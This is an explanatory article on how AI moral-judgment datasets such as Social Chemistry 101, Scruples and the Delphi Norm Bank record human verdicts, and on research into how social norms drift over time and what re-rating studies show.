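# Outdated precedents and changing social norms in AI moral judgment datasets

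## How AI systems store and use moral verdicts

Moral judgment datasets are collections of everyday situations, each with a label that records whether people found the behavior acceptable, wrong or somewhere in between. Researchers began to build large ones around 2020 to teach language models (AI systems that learn from text to predict and produce text) how people judge one another's conduct, and to test how well the models had learned it. The labels stay the same when opinions about conduct change, so an AI system that relies on old labels may apply standards that people have since dropped.

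A social norm is a shared, mostly unspoken rule about how to behave, such as not running a blender at five in the morning. A stored verdict is a recorded human judgment that an act in a described situation is acceptable, wrong or somewhere in between, kept for an AI system to learn from or consult. The people who give these judgments are called raters, and are usually paid online workers or forum users. A large collection of their verdicts is a norm dataset. In law, a precedent is a past case that judges treat as a reason to decide similar later cases the same way. A stored verdict works similarly when an AI system uses it to judge a situation that nobody has labeled.

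The best-known norm datasets are old by the standards of AI, and the first models trained on them are long obsolete. The datasets are still in use, so it matters how people made them.

### From forum post to training example

For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gathered 104,000 one-sentence situations and paid workers to write down the norms each one brought to mind. About 30,000 are titles of posts on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Another 32,000 come from a forum for confessions, 30,000 from a collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 from the headlines of the advice column Dear Abby.

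One forum post asked whether the poster was wrong to want to uninvite a possibly former friend from a wedding for running down the marriage. The researchers kept only the title, without its opening formula. They also left out the forum's votes, so the dataset's verdicts come instead from workers, who read the title and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" for it. Each rule joins a judgment to an action and is phrased as if to explain good behavior to a five-year-old. Under one rule for the wedding post, it is reasonable to withdraw an invitation from someone who is no longer a friend. Under another, it is tacky to tell someone they can't come after inviting them. The dataset includes both among its 292,000 rules.

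Next, a worker broke each rule into parts, entering the action in one field and the wording of the judgment in another. The worker then rated the judgment on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Something tacky would be rated "bad", defined in the guidelines as frowned upon, rude or unkind. The worker also recorded how much cultural pressure they felt about the action, whether it was legal where they lived, and what share of people would probably agree with the judgment.

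How workers filled in these fields matters when checking whether a verdict still holds. They labeled the judgment that the rule expressed, not their own opinion of the action. The agreement field contains a worker's guess about how many other people would agree, and no one surveyed those people. There are only 365,000 of these breakdowns for 292,000 rules. Except in a few special subsets, such as 400 rules that 50 workers each labeled, most verdicts therefore rest on one person's reading.

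The last step turns the record into training text. Forbes and colleagues joined the situation, the labels and the rule into a single string, with a marker in front of each part to show its type. They then trained several language models, including GPT-2, to predict each piece of the string from the pieces before it. For a string x made of n pieces, the model learns to make this product as large as possible:

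p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training does this by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Afterward the model can produce a rule, with labels attached, for a situation that was not in its training data. The wedding verdict and hundreds of thousands of others each changed a great many weights by tiny amounts, so the wedding verdict has no entry of its own in the model.

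### Scruples, the Norm Bank and Delphi

*Scruples* (2020) is a dataset that includes the votes Social Chemistry 101 left out. It contains 32,766 full anecdotes from Reddit with 626,714 individual judgments, and the median anecdote has eight judgments. Each verdict is a tally, which *Scruples* converts into an estimate of the probability that a member of the community holds each opinion. A second part contains 10,000 pairs of simple actions and records which action in each pair raters preferred.

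The Commonsense Norm Bank merged several existing datasets into what its makers call a moral textbook for machines. They used it to train Delphi, a system that predicts how people in the United States would judge a described act. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, and the system's public demo drew more than four million queries. The latest published account is *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

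About 1.5 million of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million judgments derive from Social Chemistry 101. That is roughly five times the number of rules in the original, because the researchers reworked the material into many forms. For example, they turned the rule that it is kind to protect the feelings of others into a statement for Delphi to agree with, and an automatic procedure produced the opposite statement, that protecting people's feelings is rude, for Delphi to reject. They also combined actions with their background situations, turned statements into questions, and varied the grammar and punctuation. One worker's verdict can therefore appear in the Norm Bank several times in different wording, and anyone who wanted to withdraw it would have to find every version.

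Delphi matched the raters' label on 92.8% of Norm Bank examples that were not in its training data, compared with 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4. This figure measures how faithfully Delphi reproduces the raters' labels, and it would reproduce outdated labels just as faithfully. Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi mainly reflects part of the US population in the twenty-first century, that norms change, and that nobody should treat the system as an authority on daily conduct.

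### A repository of cases

Delphi's makers wanted to predict what people think. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, had a more practical aim, which was to guide an AI system's replies with decided cases, much as courts in common-law countries guide themselves by precedent. A case repository in this sense is a curated collection of described situations with verdicts, meant to steer decisions on similar new situations. The group tried out its procedure on requests for legal advice. It has four steps:

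1. Collect seed cases. The researchers assembled 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a free mobile game that shows ads and sells user data asks what the company's legal strategy should cover.
2. Ask experts what matters. Twenty legal experts met in six online workshops in August 2023. They considered each case next to five styles of AI reply, which ranged from a refusal to a specific answer that cites the relevant laws, and named the facts on which the right style depends. For the game company, these included whether minors play the game and what data the advertisers collect.
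3. Multiply the cases. GPT-4 wrote new versions of a case by varying one such fact. In three versions of the game case, the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or collect it and share it with the company.
4. Ask the public. Crowd workers rate each reply from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also repair cases that GPT-4 wrote badly.

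A finished entry consists of the case and a judgment about which kinds of reply are appropriate. The judgment is therefore about the AI system's own reply, whereas the judgments in Social Chemistry 101 are about things people did.

The group's project page at the University of Washington describes how a system would use the repository. Given a new question, the system would find relevant cases and use the earlier judgments to plan its answer. The group presents this as future work and promises results from a pilot of the public ratings. In a companion paper from the same year, two members of the group, Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, applied the case-law idea to aligning human and AI judgments of socially constructed concepts. The repository paper itself is a proposal with worked examples and does not test whether a system behaves better with the repository. Feng and colleagues want the collection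 to grow, with new cases added whenever a question has no close precedent, but none of their four steps removes old cases.

### Verdicts in the weights and verdicts on file

Delphi and the case repository differ most when someone wants to change a verdict. After Delphi's public demo exposed bad answers, many of them about race, gender and other identities, its makers selected 78,131 queries from the demo and asked at least three annotators per query to correct Delphi's answers. This produced about 200,000 new question-and-answer pairs. They trained an improved model, Delphi+, on these pairs and the Norm Bank.

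The researchers tested Delphi+, the corrected model, on 8,094 statements that assign basic human rights to different groups of people. It failed to affirm the right in 0.7% of cases, compared with 1.3% for Delphi, so the correction removed about half of the failures. The researchers could only learn this by testing, because a model's weights don't store verdicts such as "uninviting a wedding guest is bad" as separate entries that an editor could find and delete.

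A repository stores moral verdicts as entries that its keepers can edit. If they change an entry, the new verdict applies the next time a system retrieves it, without any training. Feng and colleagues also point out that many different models can use the same repository, because it isn't trained into any of them.

A stored verdict is only useful if the system retrieves the right one, and a crude search often does not. As a baseline, Forbes and colleagues looked up the most similar situation in the training data and reused its rule. People rated the relevance of the output from 1 to 3, and this method scored 2.00, compared with 2.78 for the best trained model and 1.25 for a rule picked at random. Today's language models can read and weigh several retrieved cases, which should narrow the gap. However, editing the repository does not change the attitudes these models learned in training.

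Some designs fall in between. In Delphi-Hybrid, a variant of Delphi, Jiang and colleagues compare the model's predictions with written principles such as "do not kill" and look for the judgment that leaves the fewest contradictions. The principles sit outside the weights, so people can inspect and edit them. The hybrid design raised accuracy on deliberately difficult questions by 3.7% and lowered it on the Norm Bank by 2.0%. However, only a few general principles are editable this way, and the 1.7 million particular verdicts remain in the weights.

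### What a record leaves out

However a system uses a verdict, someone eventually has to decide whether it is still valid, and the records contain little information to help them decide.

The *Social Chemistry 101* paper omits the most basic detail, the date when its workers made their judgments, so a reader knows only that it was no later than 2020. The date matters even for a field as factual as legality, since laws change. *Scruples* is better dated, with data from November 2018 to April 2019.

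Information about raters is incomplete. Forbes and colleagues give aggregate figures for their 137 workers: 55% were women, 89% were white, and 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more. Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to the Norm Bank's raters, so they could only repeat what the source papers reported. ETHICS, another of those sources, reported nothing about its raters. These gaps would make it hard to find comparable people to answer the same questions today.

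The reasons for verdicts are mostly missing as well. A rule of thumb gives some idea of why an act seemed wrong, but the label comes with no explanation. In the case repository procedure, the legal experts explained their choices at length, while the members of the public who supply the final verdicts answer three questions with numbers. If people once judged an act harshly because it was dangerous, and it has since become safe, the number alone doesn't show that the reason for the verdict no longer applies.

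Social Chemistry 101 has fields for a dozen attributes of a rule, but none for a review date. *Case Repositories* does not mention a review date in its description of a complete entry either.

Fuller records are feasible, at least on a small scale. *A Perspectivist Corpus of Numbers in Social Judgements* took Norm Bank situations that contain a number and asked new raters to replace the number with the range for which they thought the verdict held. The corpus keeps each answer separate, along with the rater's demographics.

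### Old verdicts in current tests

Norm datasets are now used mainly to test models. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (2026), Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues surveyed 45 datasets used for testing and mapped which ones borrow from which. They counted 27 that are connected, most of which trace back to ETHICS, Scruples or Social Chemistry 101. A recently published dataset may therefore contain much older verdicts.

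MMLU, a widely used general exam for language models, includes moral questions that build on ETHICS and concern moral standards in the United States in 2020. OpenAI published a human translation of the exam in 2024, and a later version called Global-MMLU took 10 of its 14 human-translated languages from it. Models now answer questions in all these languages about what Americans thought in 2020. Because the questions name the year, their answers do not go out of date as norms change, but most stored verdicts do not specify a year.

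Studies from 2026 also use the old datasets directly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) uses the Norm Bank and ETHICS as test data. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions, such as "feeling joy", to situations from Social Chemistry 101 and had seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, rate the acts. Positive emotions raised a model's rating by up to 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and negative ones lowered it by up to 1.15.

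The study's main analysis uses 4,678 "contested" situations, identified by the old agreement field, which records a worker's guess. If opinion on some of them has since settled, they are in the wrong group. This probably does little harm, because the study measures how far a model's rating moves, regardless of which rating is right.

Outdated labels are a bigger problem for tests that score answers against them. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), models chose the correct label on Social Chemistry 101 only 30.9% of the time on average, while random guessing among the five options would give 20%. The paper concludes that models struggle with nuanced social expectations. That may well be true, but a model could also lose points by disagreeing with one worker's idiosyncratic label or by giving an answer that most people would now accept. Clausen and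 colleagues object to treating collected opinion as moral truth at all. Even readers who don't share that objection cannot tell from the score how much of the error comes from the models and how much from the labels.

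## Why a stored verdict goes out of date

A stale verdict is a stored verdict that was accurate when researchers collected it but that the same population would no longer give. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) gives an example from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. In 1972, over 40% of US adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question.

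Norm drift is a change over time in the verdict a population gives on the same described situation. Its causes work at very different speeds. A verdict that goes out of date during a pandemic may be valid again two years later, but one that goes out of date as one generation replaces another probably won't be.

### Five causes

People sometimes change their minds. In 2006, many Americans would have said that two men should not be allowed to marry. Kiley and Vaisey compared the answers that the same adults gave to the General Social Survey over several years and found that many had changed their views on gay marriage and kept the new ones. Leading politicians, including President Obama, announced their support for it during the same period.

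Opinion can also shift when hardly anyone changes their mind. Support for legal marijuana rose considerably too, but few adults in the same data had made a lasting change in their views. The rise came mainly from cohort replacement, as older people died and younger people with different views reached adulthood. A verdict that marijuana should stay illegal went out of date mostly because the people who held it became a smaller share of the population.

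In other cases the facts or customs around an act change. In 2019, refusing a new colleague's handshake was rude. In the spring of 2020, health authorities advised against shaking hands, and offering a handshake became inconsiderate. Handshakes later returned, and so did much of the old verdict. People could change their verdicts each time without revising their views on courtesy or on endangering others. The verdict on smoking changed more slowly. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues note in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* that smoking went from acceptable to inappropriate in many contexts over decades.

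Words also change meaning. "It is good to be gay at a wedding" would once have been advice about cheerfulness. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) point out that "gay" came to denote homosexuality only in the 1930s. They estimated the moral associations of English words in each decade from the other words that appear near them in books, and found that "democracy" moved from morally negative in the 1800s to positive today. But word associations alone don't show how much of such a shift comes from new attitudes and how much from a new sense of the word.

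Finally, the law changes. In February 2020, Massachusetts banned drivers from holding a phone. A rater there who marked a handheld call while driving as legal in 2019 would have been right, but the label would have become wrong when the ban took effect. Legal change is the easiest cause to detect because laws have effective dates, but it only settles whether the act is legal, not whether people come to see it as wrong.

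### Two things that look like drift

Some verdicts were wrong from the start. Suppose a worker misread the post about the wedding guest and marked the judgment "very good". New raters would disagree with the label, and norms would seem to have changed even though the population never held that view. This could happen with any single label in Social Chemistry 101, where most verdicts rest on one person's reading.

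A change in raters can also look like a change in norms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the General Social Survey switched from face-to-face interviews to mailed invitations to answer online. Its response rate fell from 60% in 2018 to 17% in 2021, according to Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*. Their error figures imply that the recorded share of Americans who approve of spanking children changed by about 11.6 percentage points from the previous survey. Part of that change may reflect a difference in who responded rather than a real shift in opinion, and the two surveys alone are not enough to tell how much.

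### Verdict drift and situation drift

A little notation helps to separate norm drift from another kind of change. Let s be a described situation and v a verdict, such as "acceptable". P(v | s) is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population gives verdict v on situation s. P(s) is the share of all the situations put to a system that are of type s. The overall share of "acceptable" verdicts is then

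P(v) = Σₛ P(v | s) × P(s)

Norm drift is a change in P(v | s), which machine learning researchers call concept drift. They call a change in P(s), the distribution of situations, covariate shift.

In an invented example, people ask an AI system whether they may keep their camera off, either in a large online meeting, where 90% of the public finds it acceptable, or in a job interview, where 20% does. At first 80% of the questions concern meetings, so average acceptance across all questions is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. Later the questions split evenly, and the average falls to 55%. Both stored verdicts are as accurate as before, even though the lower average makes it look as if people have become stricter. The repository may need more cases about interviews, but editing the old ones would make them less accurate.

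The line between the two kinds of drift depends on how much the description contains. Let c stand for circumstances that the description leaves out, such as whether there is a pandemic. Then

P(v | s) = Σ꜀ P(v | s, c) × P(c | s)

The verdict on "refusing a handshake" drifted in 2020 because the unstated circumstances changed. The verdict on "refusing a handshake during a pandemic" may have drifted very little, since many people would probably have found it reasonable in 2019 too. Short descriptions are therefore more exposed to changes in facts and customs than long ones. This makes Social Chemistry 101, whose situations are single sentences, somewhat more vulnerable than Scruples, which kept the full anecdotes. Changes of meaning work similarly, with c as the sense in which readers understand a word.

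A more detailed description doesn't keep a verdict from going out of date when people come to judge the same facts differently. In those cases, it helps to know whether individuals are changing their minds or younger generations with different views are replacing older ones.

### Splitting a change between minds and generations

Suppose that 46% of a population accepts unmarried couples living together, and that 58% does ten years later. Surveys also give the figures for people born before and after 1970 (again, the numbers are invented):

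| | Share of population, start | Share of population, end | Acceptance, start | Acceptance, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born before 1970 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 34% |
| Born 1970 or later | 40% | 60% | 70% | 74% |

The change within cohorts is found by adding up each group's change in acceptance times its average share of the population, which gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 points. The effect of replacement is found by adding up each group's change in population share times its average acceptance, which gives −0.20 × 32 + 0.20 × 72 = 8 points. Together they make up the 12-point rise, so two-thirds of it would have happened even if acceptance had stayed constant in both groups.

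Using only two groups makes the split crude. By the end, the later-born group includes people who were children at the start. If they are more accepting than the group's older members, their arrival counts as change within the group. Narrower bands of birth years reduce this error.

The change in norms that comes from younger generations replacing older ones is fairly predictable, because demographers know roughly how fast generations turn over. If a norm dataset recorded each rater's age along with the verdict, its maintainers could find cases where younger and older raters disagreed and expect the population's views to move toward those of the younger raters.

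The 4-point change within cohorts could mean that 4% of people changed their minds, or that 14% moved one way and 10% the other. Only a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can distinguish between these possibilities.

### How often adults durably change their minds

Kiley and Vaisey used three panels from 2006 to 2014, in each of which the General Social Survey questioned the same adults three times over four years. They tested 183 questions about attitudes and behavior against two simple models. Write yₜ for a person's answer in wave t and νₜ for whatever influences it at that moment. Under active updating, each answer starts from the last one, so changes persist:

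yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + νₜ

Under settled dispositions, each answer is a temporary departure from a fixed personal baseline U, so changes fade:

yₜ = U + νₜ

The models differ in how well the first two answers predict the third. If people update, the second answer is the better guide, because it contains the latest change. If they are settled, both are equally good. The researchers therefore estimated

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

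where β measures how predictable answers are overall and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 means settled dispositions, and values toward 1 mean updating.

Most estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion, and 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second waves. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 people would have given the new answer again in the third wave. The actual number was 147, so about 18 people, under 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. That question showed more updating than three-quarters of the others.

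Of the 183 questions, 75 showed no evidence of updating. Lasting change was most common on questions such as confidence in the executive branch, where a new president had taken office between waves. The amount of updating clearly differed by age on 22 questions, and on most of those, people aged 30 or under updated more.

If everyone shifts by the same amount in the same direction, the constant α absorbs the shift and φ does not reflect it, even though this is the kind of change that makes a verdict out of date. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) partly addressed this problem in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They analyzed each panel separately, which gave 536 sets of data. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them, and an updating model in 16%. A stricter model, with no updating and no change in the population average, fitted 83%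 acceptably. So on most questions, there was little detectable drift of any kind over four years.

Four years is a short time, though. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) objects that longer panels show people changing after major life transitions, and proposes a model that allows for both early imprinting and later change. In reply, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that researchers should have been asking how much people change rather than whether they do. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, they found that change within a person is common but generally small.

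Most stored verdicts should go out of date slowly, at about the pace of generational change. The exceptions are cases where a public controversy or a change in circumstances changes many people's views at once. It would help to know in advance which way a verdict will shift.

### Moral argument theory

Moral argument theory is an attempt to predict this from the arguments that people use. It borrows six kinds of moral concern from moral psychology and sorts them into two groups. Harm, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" concerns, about what happens to individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are "binding" concerns, about holding a group and its order together. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set out the reasoning as follows:

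1. Individualizing arguments carry weight with nearly everyone. Binding arguments carry weight with moral conservatives but not with moral liberals.
2. People occasionally hear an argument for the other side and switch, if it is of a kind that carries weight with them.
3. Only some arguments fit a given position. People defend gay marriage mostly with fairness and liberty, and oppose it mostly with purity and authority.
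4. The position with more individualizing support therefore has an "argument advantage". Liberals switch to it more often than they switch away.
5. Conservatives switch equally readily in both directions. But as liberals move, conservatives hear the advantaged position defended more often, and they follow.

The model behind this is short. Let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged position, q the liberal share of the population, and m = ql + (1 − q)c the overall share. In each time step a person hears someone else's argument with probability d. Anyone who hears the other side switches with probability s, except that liberals leave the advantaged position with a lower probability, (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the advantage. The changes in one step are

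Δl = ds[(1 − l)m − (1 − a)l(1 − m)]

Δc = ds[(1 − c)m − c(1 − m)] = dsq(l − c)

If everything starts at one half, including a and q, and ds is 0.1, then in the first step 2.5% of liberals switch to the advantaged position and 1.25% leave it, so their support rises to 51.25%. Conservative support stays at 50% because equal numbers switch each way. In the second step, conservative support rises by about 0.06 points because liberal support is now slightly higher. Over many steps, both groups move toward the advantaged position, and they move faster when a or q is larger.

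### Testing the theory

Researchers measure argument advantage by asking people which arguments could support each side of an issue, regardless of their own views. The score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the average applicability of the individualizing arguments to a position minus their average applicability to the opposite position.

The 2019 test compared such scores with 44 years of US polling on 74 moral issues. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports that the scores explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed, while binding arguments explained little.

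Strimling and colleagues then tested the theory across 94 societies, using survey data on 33 issues and argument scores from 965 people in the United States and Greece. In their preregistered analyses, argument advantage correlated with the rate of change at r = 0.87 across 10 issues from one group of surveys and r = 0.54 across 15 issues from another. Across all 33 issues the correlation was 0.63 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.83), so argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation in the rate of change. Several issues overlap, such as two questions on homosexuality and three on abortion, so they provide less evidence than 33 separate issues would.

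For each issue, the last column below shows the factor by which the odds of agreeing (the number who agree divided by the number who don't) changed per decade, calculated from the published rates.

| Position | Argument advantage | Change in odds per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | × 1.90 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | × 0.79 |
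| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | × 1.43 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | × 1.70 |
| Lying can be justified | 0.01 | × 0.93 |
| Keeping money one has found can be justified | 0.00 | × 1.40 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | × 1.15 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | × 0.68 |

The theory predicts changes in attitudes to sex, marriage and gender well. It fails on immigrants' rights, perhaps because migration itself grew, and the theory does not account for changing facts. It also predicts the wrong direction of change in attitudes to beating children, and does not predict that keeping found money would become more acceptable.

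To test the mechanism, Jansson and Strimling asked 375 Americans to rate their views on nine issues from −100 to 100, then asked again about a week later. Before answering the second time, some read a short individualizing argument on each issue, some read a binding one, and the rest read nothing. Individualizing arguments moved both liberals and conservatives by almost 6 points toward the position argued for. Binding arguments moved conservatives by 4.5 points and did not persuade liberals. This is the predicted pattern, but the effects are small, and the experiment did not test whether they lasted.

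### Objections

One objection is that moral views are unusually hard to change by argument. Luttrell and Togans (2021) cite experiments in which people who saw an attitude as a moral matter were less swayed by persuasive arguments and group pressure. Defenders can answer that the theory only requires people to switch occasionally, as long as more switch one way than the other.

The panel studies are harder to reconcile with the theory, which describes people changing their minds within a generation. Jansson and Strimling argue that opinion has moved too fast for generational differences to explain, which fits gay marriage better than marijuana. But the two findings conflict less than they seem to. If just 1% of adults changed their minds for good every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move 5 points in a decade. Much of the persuasion might also happen among teenagers, before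 they are old enough for the survey, and the advantaged position would then spread as younger cohorts replaced older ones. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities using population trends.

The causation may also run the other way. Researchers scored the arguments recently, after much of the change had happened, and people may find fairness arguments for gay marriage more applicable because that side won. The scores barely differ between young and old people, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. A better check is to score the arguments first and then wait to see how views change.

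### Could the theory flag verdicts likely to age?

In a 2022 study, Strimling and colleagues registered forecasts for US opinion on 102 issues before the next General Social Survey data came out. The new survey covered 60 of those issues. The forecasts got the direction of change right for 68% of the 60, compared with 60% for extending past trends and 50% expected from guessing. They explained only 13% of the variation in the size of the changes. Leaving out 14 issues connected with the protests after George Floyd's murder and the attack on the US Capitol raised these figures to 76% and 39%, but the researchers chose that analysis after the fact.

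The method is useful for a norm dataset mainly because it needs no past ratings of the same verdict. The dataset's maintainers could ask a new group of people which arguments apply on each side, then flag verdicts that rest mainly on authority, loyalty or purity when harm, fairness and liberty favor the opposite view. A stored verdict that a woman should not choose to have a child on her own would be near the top of the list. Because the method predicts the wrong direction roughly one time in three, maintainers could use the list to decide which verdicts to put to new raters first, but not to justify changing a label without asking anyone.

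Many everyday verdicts would probably get no useful score. In the wedding invitation dispute, the host can appeal to liberty and the guest to hurt feelings. Both are individualizing arguments, so neither side has a clear advantage. The same two groups of concerns may be more useful for manners. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* predicts that where individualizing concerns matter more, people will be more tolerant of merely vulgar behavior and less tolerant of inconsiderate behavior. On that view, an old verdict against swearing is a better candidate for rechecking than one against running a blender at five in the morning.

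## How much social norms have moved when old ratings were repeated

The most direct way to measure norm drift is to have new raters judge old items and compare their answers with the original ones. Researchers have rarely done this for everyday conduct. Two comparisons, one over 49 years and one over about 22, give usable numbers, and the larger comparison found that most verdicts had barely changed. There is much less evidence for datasets made for AI. No one appears to have fully re-rated a major norm dataset such as Social Chemistry 101, Scruples, ETHICS or the Norm Bank.

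### The United States, 1974 and 2023

In 1974 the psychologists Price and Bouffard published American college students' ratings of how appropriate 15 common behaviors would be in each of 15 situations. The scale ran from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The behaviors, which included eating, belching, fighting and shouting, came from a diary that students kept for a day. The situations ranged from a job interview to one's own room.

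*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023) repeated the 1974 ratings with 555 American adults, most of whom answered online in January 2023. The researchers kept all 15 situations and 14 of the behaviors. They dropped sleeping because a sleeping person isn't acting consciously. Each participant rated a random selection of behaviors in five random situations. The researchers then averaged each behavior's ratings across situations and subtracted the 1974 average.

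Most ratings fell somewhat, and those for fighting and arguing fell the most. To find out why some ratings fell further than others, the researchers also asked, on a scale from 1 to 5, how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable each behavior is. They reversed the first three scores, so that a high number meant less disturbance to bystanders, and averaged all four into an index. A behavior that scored one point lower on the index lost 0.55 points more in appropriateness (95% interval 0.29 to 0.81). The index explained 64% of the variation in change between behaviors.

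Nearly all of that came from the costs to bystanders. When the researchers entered costs and pleasure separately, a one-point difference in costs went with a 0.58-point difference in how much ratings changed, and pleasure made no difference (−0.01). Americans seem to have become stricter about acts that disturb or threaten other people, however much the person doing them enjoys it.

Fourteen behaviors are few for an analysis like this. One of the two largest falls was for "fight", which the main survey left out by mistake, so the researchers recruited another 150 people to rate it.

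A bigger worry is that the 1974 raters were all students, while the 2023 raters were a broader group of adults. The researchers argue that this hardly matters, because in 2023 young and old, men and women, liberals and conservatives, and people with and without degrees ordered the behaviors almost identically, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. This is good evidence for the pattern of change but weaker evidence for the general fall in ratings, since a correlation doesn't measure differences in average ratings. If students rated every behavior one point higher than other adults do, the correlation would still be perfect, but the change in raters would make norms appear to have become stricter since 1974.

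Even the pattern of larger drops for behaviors that bother bystanders could come partly from how people use the scale. If the 2023 raters were simply more willing to give very low scores, ratings would fall most for the least appropriate behaviors, which tend to be the ones that bother bystanders.

### Twenty-two societies, 2000 to 2024

Between 2000 and 2003, Gelfand and colleagues had people in many countries rate 12 behaviors in 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library and a party, on a six-step scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* repeated the ratings for the same 120 combinations in 2023 and 2024, and its main comparison covers 22 societies. The table shows how far each behavior's average rating moved across situations and societies.

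| Behavior | Average change in rating | Share of societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 91% |
| Swearing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Bargaining | 0.00 | 41% |
| Singing | 0.00 | 41% |
| Talking | −0.02 | 45% |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 36% |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 41% |
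| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

Despite the paper's title, the overall rise was tiny, and people still disapprove of what they disapproved of twenty years ago. After adjusting for age and gender, the rise was 0.03 points (95% interval 0.01 to 0.05) on a scale whose ends are five points apart.

The small changes are credible mainly because they were so consistent. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies and headphones in 21, and a sampling accident in one country is unlikely to recur in twenty others. But a change of method that affected every country could produce the same consistency. Each person rated all 120 combinations in the older study, but only a random subset in the newer one.

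Ratings of behaviors that people associate with vulgarity fell relative to the rest, although the researchers had expected people to become more tolerant of merely vulgar behavior. They suggest that people may increasingly see vulgarity as a way of harming those who have to witness it. They cite cursing as a behavior that became less accepted, but their own table shows a slight rise in its rating. Judgments of swearing have hardly changed in two decades, although there were theoretical reasons to think old judgments against it needed rechecking.

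Some of the larger changes may have little to do with values. Headphones are far more common in public than they were in 2000, and people may have got used to them. Repeated ratings also cover only behaviors that were rated the first time. The survey added "use a mobile phone" as a new behavior, so it can't show how judgments of phone use have changed.

### Why the overall direction differs

The American ratings mostly fell and the international ones rose slightly, partly because the studies covered different behaviors. Seven appear in both in some form: arguing, laughing, kissing, crying, talking, eating and reading. The American study also included fighting, shouting, belching, running and jumping, most of which disturb people nearby. The international study included using headphones, which spares other people the noise.

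With so few behaviors in the table, the average change depends heavily on which ones are included. The 12 changes average +0.06, but without crying and headphones they would average −0.04. The studies' results agree much more on particular behaviors than on the overall direction of change. In both, arguing became less acceptable, and inconsiderate behavior became less acceptable relative to other behaviors.

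The two comparisons also differ in their periods, participants and some of the situations they cover. The American one begins a quarter of a century earlier, so norms could have tightened between 1974 and 2000 and then relaxed a little. It covers a single country, and its earlier raters were students while its later ones were a broader sample. In the international study, students still made up more than half of the new sample. The American study asked about church and football games, and the international one asked about funerals and libraries.

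Maintainers of a norm dataset therefore can't fix its old labels with one general correction. Making every old label slightly more permissive, or slightly stricter, would worsen about as many as it improved.

Ratings from two time points also don't show how a norm changed in between, as the international researchers acknowledge. The rating for crying might have risen by 0.025 points every year, or by the whole 0.56 in the last five years. A verdict can even go out of date and become accurate again between surveys. If someone had asked about handshakes in 2002 and again in 2024, they might have found no change and missed the effect of the pandemic. A third round of ratings would help with this, and it would also show whether the first two differed because norms changed or because different people answered.

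### Norm datasets: a partial re-rating

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a repeat of Social Chemistry 101, although its aim was to find out whose views AI datasets reflect. The researchers posted 300 items on which the original workers had expected the public to split about evenly on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves. From April 2022 to May 2023, 612 people gave 11,294 ratings on the same five-point scale, from "very bad" to "very good".

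The average ratings of people from English-speaking countries correlated with the old labels at r = 0.76, so the old labels account for about 58% of the variation in the new ratings. Some of the remaining 42% could be norm drift, but there are several other explanations:

- The raters were different. More than three-quarters of the ratings with a known age came from people under 30, while most of the original workers were older than that.
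- The question had changed. The volunteers gave their own opinion, which the original labels don't record.
- After each answer, the volunteers saw how an AI system and other people from their country had responded, which may have influenced their later answers.
- The items were controversial ones, where even two groups of raters on the same day would often disagree.

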